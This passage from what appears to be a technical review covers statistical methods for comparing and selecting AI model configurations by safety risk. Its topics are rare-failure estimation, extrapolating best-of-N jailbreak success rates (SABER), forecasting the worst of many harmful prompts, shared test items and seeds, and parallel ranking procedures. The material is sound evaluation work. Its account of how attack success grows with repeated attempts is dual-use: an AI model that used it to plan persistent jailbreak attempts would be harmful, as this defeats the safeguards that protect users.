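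Suppose the configuration also fails on 0.1% of all other requests, which doubles its overall rate. The 500 runs on other requests have a 61% chance of missing this fault. If they miss it, the estimate stays near 0.1% with a small standard error, so the evaluator can't tell from the results that it is too low. Rankings can be wrong for the same reason, since a test aimed at one configuration's weakness can make another with a different weakness look safe.

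He, Jiang and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as circular, because designing a good sampler requires knowing the answer the evaluator is looking for. One remedy is to update the sampler as results arrive. *Adaptive sequential procedures for quantile selection with importance sampling* (Tsai, Jiang and Luo, 2025) uses this approach in selection procedures for extreme quantiles. However, an adaptive sampler still has to encounter a type of failure before it can concentrate on that type.

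### Extrapolating from milder outcomes

An evaluator can also infer the probability of a rare outcome from less extreme outcomes. Ahn and Kim (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization*, compare candidates by the probability that harm exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the evaluator only counts runs above the threshold, the best achievable exponent usually falls to zero as the threshold rises. As an alternative, they assume a known family of distributions and compare the parameter that controls the far tail, such as the variance for normal outcomes.

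The tests used ten candidates and six families of distributions, with budgets of up to 20,000 runs. The procedure made fewer errors than either an equal split or an allocation based on counting. In each test, the procedure was given the correct family, which an evaluator of AI systems would rarely know.

The tail parameter can also give the wrong answer when the assumed distribution family is correct. Suppose harm is normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 for one candidate, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2 for another. The second has the larger variance, but it is riskier only at thresholds above 30. The first exceeds a threshold of 8 in 0.13% of runs, and the second practically never does.

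*Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (Deo and Murthy, 2020) assumes only that the tail keeps the same shape at different scales. If the probability of harm above x is proportional to x^(−γ), CVaR at 0.1% is 10^(1/γ) times CVaR at 1%, or about 3.2 times for γ = 2. The extrapolation is too high if harm has a maximum just beyond the observed range, and too low if a different and worse kind of failure begins there. With Y, 37% of samples of 100 runs would contain only zeros, so there would be nothing to extrapolate from.

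*Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation* (2025) describes the same dilemma. Methods that assume no particular distribution perform much worse in extreme tails because they have few samples there, while methods that assume a distribution may choose the wrong one.

### Risk over many attempts

A failure that is unlikely in one attempt can become likely when users try many times. If one attempt at a prompt produces a harmful response with probability θ, then N independent attempts produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The attack success rate against a candidate at N attempts is this probability averaged over all prompts.

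If every prompt succeeds 1% of the time with candidate A, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on 63% of prompts. If 5% of prompts succeed half the time with candidate B and the rest never do, B's single-attempt rate is higher, at 2.5%, but 100 attempts produce a success on only 5% of prompts. A becomes riskier than B at five attempts. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many attempts are realistic before judging which candidate is riskiest.

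Feng, Liu and colleagues observed such a reversal between two attack methods tested on the same model in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). The method with the lower single-attempt success rate had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt. At 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 93% of prompts and the other on 75%.

Their estimator, SABER, predicts the rate at many attempts from a smaller number. It assumes that θ varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and estimates both from the number of successes on each prompt. For large N, the share of prompts that have never succeeded is then proportional to N^(−a). If S(n) is the success rate observed at n attempts, the prediction is

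S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^a.

For example, if 60% of prompts have succeeded within 100 attempts and a = 0.4, the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 84%. With a = 0.2, it is 75%. A smaller a therefore means slower growth under Feng and colleagues' formula, although they remark that a small a means rapid growth.

SABER was tested on 159 harmful prompts, using three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Each of the 12 combinations used 100 attempts per prompt, or 15,900 runs, to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. SABER's average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method that substitutes each prompt's observed success rate for θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The simpler method did worse largely because it predicts that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and its prediction was too low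 in nine of the 12 combinations.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a better selection. The two models can be compared six times, once for each combination of attack method and judge. SABER's predictions identified the riskier model in five comparisons, and the simpler method's in all six. The comparison SABER got wrong was nearly a tie, with true rates of 88.6% and 88.0%, so the simpler method was probably lucky there. But the simpler method's errors were nearly always in the same direction, so they had little effect on the ranking.

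With 400 runs per configuration, an evaluator could make ten attempts at each of 40 prompts. In two combinations with all 159 prompts, ten attempts per prompt were enough to predict the rates at 20 and 50 attempts to within 2 points. In a separate test, using only 40 prompts raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The Beta assumption can also mislead because it implies that every prompt eventually succeeds, so the predicted rate approaches 100% even for a candidate whose true rate would stay at 5%.

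### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

SABER extrapolates to more attempts at similar prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to more prompts, asking how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be when the evaluator has tested at most 1,000. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability θ of the harmful behaviour for each tested prompt, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln θ).
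2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the fraction of interest, such as 1 in 90,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line implies that −ln θ for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the probability θ is 0.1% for the worst of 100 prompts and 1% for the worst of 1,000, this factor is 2/3, and the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 13% for the worst of 100,000.

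Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true probability 72% of the time, but large misses raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the tested requests.

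Most of these tests used the model's computed probability of one specific output, which takes one calculation per request. Estimating the probability of any useful answer required 100 to 500 sampled responses per request, so testing 1,000 requests would take at least 100,000 runs. In 75% of cases in a smaller experiment of this kind, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest saving runs by dropping requests that are unlikely to be among the ten highest, which is itself a selection problem.

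The fit depends on only ten requests, so another sample can give a quite different forecast. The forecast also can't account for a kind of failure that none of the tested requests provoke, and it relies on later requests coming from the same distribution.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should generate test requests, aiming to find the most dangerous request with a given amount of computing. One model needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per request as the other. Choosing by forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests per model was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' worst requests differed in probability by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Forecasts this rough could reveal a very large difference in tail risk between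 two candidates, but they are a poor basis for choosing between candidates with similar risk.

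## Shared test items and common random numbers

The calculations so far treat the runs of different configurations as independent, as if each had its own random draw of test items. Most evaluators instead give every configuration the same items. An item that makes one configuration fail often makes the others fail too, so an unlucky draw shifts all the failure rates together, and much of the shift cancels when the evaluator compares them. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers because they start every simulated system from the same random seed, so that competing factory layouts, for example, receive the same sequence of orders.

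### The variance of a difference

Let X_A be 1 if configuration A fails on a randomly drawn item and 0 if it passes, and define X_B in the same way. If c is the correlation between them, expanding the square of the difference and averaging gives

Var(X_A − X_B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2cσ_Aσ_B.

With separate items, c is zero and the variance is 0.210 + 0.182 = 0.392 per item. With shared items and a correlation of 0.7, the last term subtracts 0.274, leaving a variance of 0.118. That is about 3.3 times smaller, so 121 shared items distinguish A from B as well as 400 separate ones.

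For pass/fail outcomes, the variance of the per-item difference between configurations A and B equals the share of items on which they disagree, minus the squared gap between their failure rates. At a correlation of 0.7, only A fails on 9.1% of items and only B fails on 3.1%. Both have the same outcome on the other 88%, so those items add nothing to the difference between the failure rates.

Two configurations with different failure rates can't agree on every item, which limits the correlation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the formulas for the limits, which are −0.37 and 0.86 for A and B.

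| Correlation between A and B | Variance per item | Shared items as precise as 400 separate ones | Chance that B overtakes A in 400 shared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.37 (they never fail on the same item) | 0.536 | 547 | 5.1% |
| 0 | 0.392 | 400 | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.275 | 280 | 1.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.118 | 121 | 0.02% |
| 0.86 (B fails only where A does) | 0.056 | 57 | 0 |

Sharing test items hurts when the systems' scores are negatively correlated. This could happen if A's safeguards miss only attacks written as code and B's miss only attacks in rare languages. A sample with too many code attacks would make A look worse and B look better, so separate items would be better. Görder and Kolonko (2014), in *Ranking and Selection*, expect positive correlation in many optimisation problems, since a scenario that is hard for one solution tends to be hard for all. The correlation is probably positive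 in most AI tests too, and a pilot on shared items will show whether it is.

The upper limit on the correlation is 0.51 for A and D and 0.35 for A and E. Sharing items therefore helps most with close rivals, where the evaluator most needs it. It improves only the comparisons, so if the items happen to be unusually easy, every configuration's estimated failure rate will still be too low.

Repeated attempts make sharing items more valuable. With ten attempts at each of 40 separate items, and 30% of a run's variance due to differences between items, B overtook A about 16% of the time. If the two configurations share the 40 items, and their underlying failure rates have a correlation of 0.9 across items, the chance falls to about 2.8%, the same as with 400 independent runs each.

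### Procedures that use the correlation

Goldsman, Kim and Nelson (2005) note that common random numbers can improve some selection procedures without weakening their guarantees. Kim and Nelson's elimination procedure benefits, for example, because it estimates variances from the differences between paired runs. In the earlier example, it eliminated D after 83 runs. If the 50 pilot runs had used shared items, and D had failed only where A failed too, the variance of the difference would have been 0.163 instead of 0.286, and the procedure would have dropped D straight after the pilot. On the expected path with a correlation of 0.7, it drops B after about 88 items instead of 290.

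*Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* (Nelson and Matejcik, 1995) gives two indifference-zone procedures that exploit shared items. One uses Bonferroni's inequality and is conservative whatever the correlations. The usual two-stage design of this type runs a shared pilot, finds the pair of candidates whose difference has the largest variance S², and gives every candidate t²S²/δ² runs, where t is a constant. For five configurations, 50 pilot items, 95% confidence and δ = 0.06, t is about 2.31. Each configuration then needs about 580 runs with separate items. With shared items and the greatest possible overlap in failures, each needs about 280, or 1,400 in total, which is within the budget. The figure of 280 comes from A and E, although their large gap makes them the easiest pair to tell apart.

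Nelson and Matejcik's other procedure avoids Bonferroni's inequality by assuming that the difference between any two candidates has the same variance. If this assumption fails, the error can slightly exceed α. Pass/fail outcomes usually violate it when candidates have different failure rates. In the running example, the variance of the difference is 0.118 for A and B at a correlation of 0.7, but at least 0.188 for A and E.

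### Why sharing favours equal numbers of runs

Only items that both candidates have attempted can cancel. If A has N_A runs, B has N_B, and the one with fewer runs has attempted a subset of the other's items, the difference between their sample means has variance

σ_A²/N_A + σ_B²/N_B − 2cσ_Aσ_B / max(N_A, N_B).

Suppose A and B have 800 runs between them. Changing the split from 400 each to 500 for A and 300 for B raises the variance of their estimated difference by 5% if they use separate items, and by 62% if they use shared items with a correlation of 0.7. The increase is larger with shared items because 200 of A's items no longer have a counterpart among B's.

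Extra runs of the noisier candidate, A, are worthwhile only if σ_A² − σ_B² exceeds 2cσ_Aσ_B, where c is the correlation between A and B. For this pair, an equal split is best if the correlation is above 0.07. For A and E, the threshold is 0.81, which their correlation can't reach, so A should still get more runs than E.

OCBA therefore needs a different formula when candidates share items. Michael Fu and colleagues published a version for correlated sampling in 2007. Görder and Kolonko point out that this version assumes the covariances are known, so in practice the evaluator has to estimate them from a pilot. With k candidates, the evaluator must estimate k(k − 1)/2 correlations, and estimates from a small pilot will be poor when failures are rare.

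Görder and Kolonko's own procedure handles unequal numbers of runs by putting the random seeds in a fixed order and giving each new run of a candidate the first seed that the candidate hasn't had yet. An evaluator could do the same with a randomly ordered list of test items. Any gaps in a candidate's record then come at the end of the list, so the procedure can correct for them. If A has attempted 500 items and B only the first 300, and A's failure rate is higher on all 500 than on the first 300, the later items were probably harder, so the procedure raises B's estimated failure rate. In the example with 500 and 300 runs, this correction reduces the penalty from 62% to about 22% if the covariances are known. When they aren't, Görder and Kolonko use an approximation, which kept errors well below the permitted level in their tests. Their procedure also used fewer runs than KN++ at various levels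 of correlation.

### Synchronized Successive Rejects

Elimination procedures fit well with shared items because all surviving candidates have had the same number of runs. *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), a version of Successive Rejects that makes paired comparisons by giving all surviving models the same questions.

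The algorithm has no settings to tune, and its performance guarantee improves as the models become more similar. Standard inequalities show why such a guarantee is possible. After 560 runs of each model on separate items, Hoeffding's inequality puts an upper bound of 13% on the chance that B beats A. It ignores correlation, so it can't show the benefit of sharing items. Applying it to the paired differences on shared items gives a weaker bound of 36%. Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the difference, gives a bound of 0.07% for shared items with a correlation of 0.7.

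The actual chance is even lower. The next table gives the probability of failing to select A with 2,000 total runs if A has a correlation of 0.7 with both B and C.

| Procedure | Separate items | Shared items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.8% | 0.02% |
| OCBA's targets | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| OCBA after a pilot of 80 runs each | 0.4% | under 0.01% |
| Successive Rejects | 1.2% | 0.002% |

An equal split on shared items does better than OCBA's targets, with or without sharing. OCBA gains little here because nearly all its remaining errors come from D and E, which have only 35 and 12 runs. The larger pilot fixes this. When the correlation is high, sharing items is simpler and more effective than optimising the allocation.

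Lyu and colleagues tested SySRs on 15 standard benchmarks. It had the lowest average error rate of the methods compared, and it needed the smallest budget to identify the best model reliably in the worst case. According to the lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*, the method could reduce costs by a factor of three.

SySRs did less well in an outside comparison. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) used it as a baseline for a Bayesian method, GittinsEval. With 103 to 152 candidates, GittinsEval generally matched or beat SySRs and the other non-Bayesian methods on small budgets, and its lead was clearer with 1,500 candidates. The better of its two versions based its prior on average scores from the test data, which a real evaluator would not have. Still, GittinsEval treats candidates as independent, so its results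 suggest that exploiting similarity between candidates matters less when there are many of them and few runs for each.

### Sharing the model's own randomness

Two models can differ on the same item by chance alone, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and a sampler then picks one at random. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) removes part of this randomness by giving every model's sampler the same random seed.

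Their sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Models that share a seed add the same random numbers, so if they assign the same probabilities, they pick the same token. Each model's own distribution of responses stays the same, and so does its average score. For any one prompt, the variances satisfy

Var(difference, separate seeds) = Var(difference, shared seed) + 2 Cov(scores, shared seed).

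A positive covariance therefore reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose a prompt allows only two one-token responses, one harmful and one safe. Model A gives the harmful one 30% of the time and model B 24%. With a shared seed, B gives the harmful response only when A does too. The variance of the difference falls from 0.392 to 0.056, a drop of twice the covariance of 0.168. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also prove that sharing a seed helps when the correct response is a single token out of many, if the models are similar enough.

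The experiments used three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three compressed versions of the largest. On college computer science questions, sharing a seed reduced the number of samples needed to compare the two smallest models to a given accuracy by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. It also disappears if the models always output the most probable token, as they do in many multiple-choice tests, because there is no sampling noise to remove.

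The method requires the models to share a vocabulary, since each random number is assigned to a particular token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to work character by character, but the conversion relies on approximations that might change how the models compare. The evaluator also needs access to the next-token probabilities, which outside testers often lack. A developer comparing several configurations of one model would meet both requirements. The saving would probably be smaller for long agent runs, because once two runs diverge, the same random numbers act on different probabilities.

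Similar models sometimes give identical responses, which saves on scoring too. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scoring What Matters* that if two models give the same response, its score cancels from their difference, so it doesn't need to be scored. They compared a small language model with later versions of itself from three training runs. They skipped these scores and used a method that makes identical responses more common, which together cut the total cost of generation and scoring by 46% to 51% at a similar precision. The saving on scores depends on reporting only differences. An evaluator who also wants the first model's own average score, such as its failure rate, has to score every distinct response.

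### Rankings from pairwise preferences

Sharing a seed doesn't change average scores, but it can change a ranking based on which of two responses a judge prefers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show this with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has one preferred response and one other response, and a model wins a comparison if it gives the preferred response and its opponent doesn't.

| Model | Chance of preferred response, prompt 1 | Chance of preferred response, prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate seeds | Average win rate, shared seed |
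|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

Model 1 ranks last with separate seeds and first with a shared seed, and more samples would not remove the disagreement. The shared-seed ranking matches the order of the models' average chances of giving the preferred response, which are 0.700, 0.690 and 0.695. With separate seeds, two models that are both uncertain about a prompt often beat each other by luck, which raises both win rates. In this example, subtracting losses from wins would make the rankings agree, because each pair's result would then be the gap between the two models' average chances under either choice of seeds.

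The effect also appeared with real models. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to 500 user questions, with ten seeds for each. With separate seeds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first, with win rates of 0.386 and 0.383. With shared seeds, the original ranked first alone, with a win rate of 0.367 to the compressed version's 0.356. Safety evaluators could see similar changes if they ask a judge which of two responses is more harmful, but not if they score each response as a pass or a failure.

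### Gaps too small to resolve

Kotawala uses the variance of the paired difference to check whether a benchmark has enough items to support its ranking. The number of items needed for a two-sided 5% test to detect a gap g with probability 80% is

N* = 7.85 × Var(X_A − X_B) / g².

Kotawala calls the gap resolved if the benchmark has at least N* items. For A and B, N* is 258 if the correlation is 0.7 and 856 if it is zero. Testing both on the same 400 items would therefore resolve the gap, but testing each on a separate set of 400 would not.

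On an older public leaderboard, Kotawala compared five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Eleven of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, including all seven in which the models were within 2 percentage points. All 23 gaps above 5 points were resolved. Accounting for the pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved.

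A ranking can be correct even when the gap is unresolved. The standard is stricter than selection requires, since A still ranks ahead of B 97% of the time with 400 separate items per configuration, well short of N*. Kotawala also calculates N* from the observed gap, which is unreliable when two models are nearly tied.

A common shortcut for estimating how many items a test needs is to take the number that a standard calculator gives for two independent groups and multiply it by one minus the correlation. This makes tests look more adequate than they are, because it applies the correction to the variance of one model's score instead of the variance of the difference. For pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 items with three of the five tools that Kotawala examined, but the correct number is 1,028.

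N* also assumes that items are independent draws, which is doubtful when a benchmark groups them by subject. When Kotawala allowed for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models rose from four to six. The fourth- and fifth-placed models were 6.6 percentage points apart, and the calculation that assumed independence suggested that 432 questions would resolve this gap. But much of the gap came from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

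## Thousands of candidates and parallel computing

Ten models, ten system prompts, ten sets of tools and five reasoning budgets combine into 5,000 configurations. Hong and colleagues note that researchers typically used the classic procedures for fewer than 500 candidates, but three scheduling decisions with 50 options each produce 125,000. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, 100 runs of each of the 5,000 configurations would cost $920,000. Searching this many configurations is therefore realistic mainly for short, cheap tests, such as single prompts scored by an automated judge.

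### What goes wrong with many candidates

Most guarantees divide the permitted error α among the best candidate's rivals, so each candidate needs more runs as the number of candidates, k, grows. With δ = 0.06 and α = 0.05, the sharper Hoeffding bound requires about 1,200 runs per candidate when k = 5 and 3,200 when k = 5,000. The total rises from about 6,100 runs to 16 million.

As the number of candidates grows, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of runs. Kim and Nelson's procedure compares every pair of survivors in every round, and 5,000 candidates form 12.5 million pairs, while a million form 500 billion. In *Efficient Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments*, Ni, Henderson and colleagues (2015) estimate that each round can easily waste thousands of processor-hours if one processor compares a million candidates while a thousand others wait. Comparison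 time matters less in AI testing, because an agent's run can last minutes, whereas their simulated runs took about a third of a millisecond each. Even 12.5 million comparisons take almost no time next to a run that long.

A more serious problem for AI testing is that fast runs finish first. Suppose a configuration carries out a harmful task in 30% of runs, which take ten minutes each, and refuses in the rest, which take one minute each. If 100 runs start together, every result that arrives in the first nine minutes is a refusal, and a procedure that uses results as they arrive may eliminate the configuration as safe. Ni and colleagues avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance, waiting for all of them, and using the results in the order in which the runs were assigned. But waiting leaves processors idle if nothing else is ready to run.

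### Elimination on many processors

*Fully Sequential Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking-and-Selection Problems in Parallel Computing Environments* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2015) describes procedures that avoid idle time by giving each worker processor a new simulation run as soon as it finishes the last one. A master processor assigns the runs one at a time, cycling through the surviving candidates in a fixed order.

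They offer two ways to handle results that come back out of order. Vector filling restores the original order before comparing candidates. Hong and colleagues point out that this can take a lot of memory and that a lost result leaves a gap in the record. The other method, asymptotic parallel selection, uses the results as they arrive:

1. At the end of each cycle, the master's queue contains a phantom candidate that needs no run.
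2. When the phantom comes up, the master compares all pairs of survivors on the results received so far.
3. It eliminates any candidate that trails another by more than a permitted shortfall, and the next cycle begins.

The phantom bounds the mismatch between the two orders, so the mismatch has less effect as runs accumulate. The guarantee on the probability of correct selection (PCS) therefore holds only in the limit as δ goes to zero. According to Ni and colleagues, the method can handle up to about 10,000 candidates.

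Their own Good Selection Procedure shares out the comparisons as well as the runs:

1. Take an initial sample of every candidate, estimate the variances and drop clear losers.
2. Divide the survivors among the workers. As batches of runs come in, each worker compares the candidates in its own group with each other and with the leaders of other groups.
3. After a set number of batches, apply Rinott's formula to the remaining candidates, complete their runs and select the highest sample mean.

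With 5,000 candidates and 50 workers, each worker would compare 4,950 pairs within its group and 4,900 pairs involving other groups' leaders. Batch sizes are proportional to σ/√T, where T is the average time per run, so a candidate with the same σ whose runs take four times as long gets half as many runs per batch. For normal outcomes, the procedure guarantees a probability of good selection (PGS) of at least 1 − α, however many near-ties there are.

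Ni and colleagues tested the procedure on the design of a three-station production line, using 64 processors to compare 3,249 and 57,624 designs and 1,024 processors to compare 1,016,127. The largest problem took 260 seconds and 320 million runs, or about 315 per design. A version without the repeated comparisons in step 2 needed 1.9 billion runs. On the smallest problem, at the same tolerance, that simpler version needed slightly fewer runs than the full procedure.

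Waiting slowed the procedure in another test, which included a version written for Hadoop, a system that makes all workers finish each round before the next begins. With batches of 100 runs, the Hadoop version took 1,300 seconds on the largest problem instead of 120, and the processors spent 12% of their time on runs instead of 91%. Hadoop's advantage is that it recovers automatically when a processor fails.

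In *Speeding Up Paulson’s Procedure for Large-Scale Problem Using Parallel Computing*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2021) cut the comparisons further by checking each candidate only against a current leader, so the number of comparisons per round grows in proportion to k instead of k².

### How fast the budget must grow

Adding processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the goal is to find the configuration that fails most often, and configuration A fails 30% of the time while 4,999 others all fail 24% of the time. With 400 runs each, or 2 million in total, the highest observed rate among the others will typically be about 32%, so an equal split selects A only about one time in five. With k candidates, the largest random error is roughly √(2 ln k) standard deviations, so the runs per candidate must grow in proportion to ln k, and the total in proportion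 to k ln k, to keep the probability of correct selection (PCS) from falling toward zero.

*Review of Large-Scale Simulation Optimization* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 proof that if the budget grows more slowly than k ln k, PCS tends to zero even under the best fixed allocation calculated from the true means and variances. OCBA approximates that allocation, so it has the same weakness.

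The budget must grow at least in proportion to k, since every candidate needs a run. A fixed-budget procedure is called sample optimal if, for some constant c, a budget of ck runs keeps PCS above a positive level as k grows. The usual proofs assume that the best candidate's lead stays above some positive value. A procedure can meet this definition even if c is large or the PCS is low.

### Knockout tournaments

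Zhong and Hong achieve linear growth under fixed precision in *Knockout-Tournament Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection in Parallel Computing Environments* (2022), by reducing the number of rivals that the best candidate has to beat:

1. Put the candidates into pairs.
2. In round r, use Kim and Nelson's procedure to choose the winner of each pair, with a permitted error of α/2^r.
3. Pair up the winners, and repeat until one candidate is left.

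With 5,000 candidates, the best one has to survive at most 13 rounds instead of beating 4,999 rivals. The permitted errors add up to less than α. Later matches need more runs because their permitted errors are smaller, but there are fewer of them. The cost of a match in round r grows roughly like ln(2^r/α), and there are about k/2^r matches, so the total is proportional to

k · Σ ln(2^r/α)/2^r ≤ k · [ln(1/α) + 2 ln 2].

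The expression in brackets does not depend on k.

Each processor can run a tournament among its own candidates without contacting the others, and a final stage compares the local winners. The two candidates in a match can also share test items, which Hong and colleagues describe as difficult to arrange in the procedures of Luo and Ni.

When two candidates are nearly tied, a match may eliminate the better one. If each match could lose up to δ this way, the losses over 13 rounds could add up to 13δ. Zhong and Hong's procedure can also guarantee a good selection by dividing δ among the rounds, but the smaller tolerances require more runs.

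*Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" Procedures for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2024) proves that another divide-and-conquer design, which groups candidates into clusters, is sample optimal under both fixed precision and a fixed budget.

### A greedy procedure

In *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection*, Li, Fan and Hong (2023) found that a much cruder rule also achieves linear growth. It runs every candidate once, then gives each further run to the candidate with the highest sample mean at that point. When the budget runs out, it selects the candidate with the highest sample mean.

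To see why this works, suppose first that the best candidate's mean is known exactly. The procedure runs a rival only while the rival's sample mean is above that value. Once it falls below, the rival gets no more runs. The selection is correct if the budget lasts until every rival has crossed this boundary. Each crossing takes a random number of runs, but the average over thousands of rivals is nearly constant, so the total grows in proportion to k. If outcomes are normal with standard deviation σ and every rival trails by γ, the average is C(γ/σ) runs, where

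C(x) = exp(Σ Φ(−x√n)/n), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

For γ = 0.2σ, this is only about four runs per rival.

In practice the best candidate's sample mean also fluctuates, so the boundary becomes the lowest value that sample mean ever reaches. This minimum is within γ₀ of the true mean with probability 1/C(γ₀/σ). When it is, each rival needs at most C((γ − γ₀)/σ) runs on average. With γ = 0.2σ and γ₀ = 0.15σ, about 15 runs per candidate give a PCS of 19% in the limit of large k.

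Li and colleagues simulated this case with 4 to 4,096 candidates and 100 runs per candidate. OCBA's PCS fell towards zero as k grew, while the greedy procedure's PCS settled at around 25%. A larger budget would hardly help, because the PCS for large k cannot exceed 1/C(γ/σ), which is also about 25% here. If the best candidate's sample mean ever falls below its rivals' true mean, the budget runs out before all the rivals' sample means have dropped below it.

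With pass/fail outcomes, this is the same problem OCBA has with small pilots, here with a pilot of only one run. Configuration A has a 70% chance of passing that run. If it passes and any other configuration has failed, A never gets another run.

The remedy is to give every candidate n₀ runs before the greedy phase. Li and colleagues prove that this explore-first version is consistent, meaning that a large enough constant number of runs per candidate brings PCS as close to 1 as desired for any k. Adding a short greedy phase makes an equal split sample optimal, which it isn't by itself, and the number of greedy runs needed per candidate falls exponentially as n₀ grows. With 8,192 candidates and 80% of the budget spent on exploration, PCS rose above 90% at 800 runs per candidate. Exploration shares from about 50% to 80% gave similar results.

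They also tried a version with seeding, which spends a fifth of the budget on a rough ranking and then explores the higher-ranked candidates more heavily. The table shows their results on the production-line problem with 100 runs per design and a tolerance of 0.01.

| Procedure | PCS, 3,249 designs | PGS, 3,249 designs | PCS, 41,624 designs | PGS, 41,624 designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget tournament | 40% | 94% | 40% | 71% |
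| Explore-first greedy | 38% | 89% | 30% | 58% |
| Explore-first greedy with seeding | 59% | 100% | 63% | 92% |
| Sequential Halving | 63% | 100% | 69% | 96% |

Sequential Halving did best in all four test problems, although only a modified version of it had been proved sample optimal. An evaluator with 5,000 configurations should probably start with Sequential Halving, since knowing only that a procedure's required sample size grows linearly with the number of candidates, k, is little help in predicting its performance at a particular k.

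These procedures also treat the candidates as unrelated. In the example, 500 configurations share each model, so results for one configuration probably help predict results for the others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that using these relationships could make selection more efficient. Earlier work on large-scale selection also covered only sub-Gaussian outcomes, which excludes outcomes with heavier tails, such as graded harm or cost. *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration* (2025) therefore studies upper-confidence-bound algorithms for heavier-tailed outcomes.

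### Comparing candidates with a standard

Parallel adaptive survivor selection (PASS), developed by Pei, Nelson and Hunter, compares each candidate with a standard instead of with other candidates. Fan and colleagues describe a version called bi-PASS in their review, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the surviving candidates.
2. Set the standard to a weighted average of the survivors' sample means.
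3. Eliminate candidates that are clearly below the standard.

The standard rises as weak candidates drop out. Suppose equal numbers of configurations fail 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. The standard starts at about 9%, which eliminates the first two groups, and then rises to 15%, which eliminates the third. Each round needs one comparison per survivor, and the master and workers exchange only a few numbers.

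PASS aims to keep all the good candidates rather than find a single winner. It guarantees a limit on the expected false elimination rate, which is the average share of good candidates that it eliminates. If 100 of the 5,000 configurations are good and the limit is 5%, PASS eliminates at most five of them on average. A procedure can meet this limit by giving each good candidate at most a 5% chance of elimination, so it doesn't need to divide α by the number of candidates. According to Zhao and Eckman, bi-PASS is arguably the state of the art in adaptive screening, and the commercial simulation package Simio includes it.

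### When the exact winner stops mattering

Near-ties are almost unavoidable when thousands of candidates come from combining a few components. Of Ni and colleagues' 1,016,127 designs, 97 came within 0.1 of the best throughput, 41.66, and 866 came within 1. If the reasoning budget hardly affects safety, every dangerous combination of model, prompt and tools appears five times with nearly the same failure rate. Finding the riskiest of the five would take many runs and tell a developer little about what to fix.

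One alternative is to select the top m. A correct selection then means identifying exactly the m riskiest candidates, so the relevant gap is between the candidates ranked m and m + 1. That gap can also be tiny, which is a reason to accept any m candidates that are good enough. *Efficient Budget Allocation for Large-Scale LLM-Enabled Virtual Screening* (2024) studies this goal for searches that use language models to help evaluate many options. It proves that the budget must still grow at least in proportion to k when the number of good candidates stays bounded.

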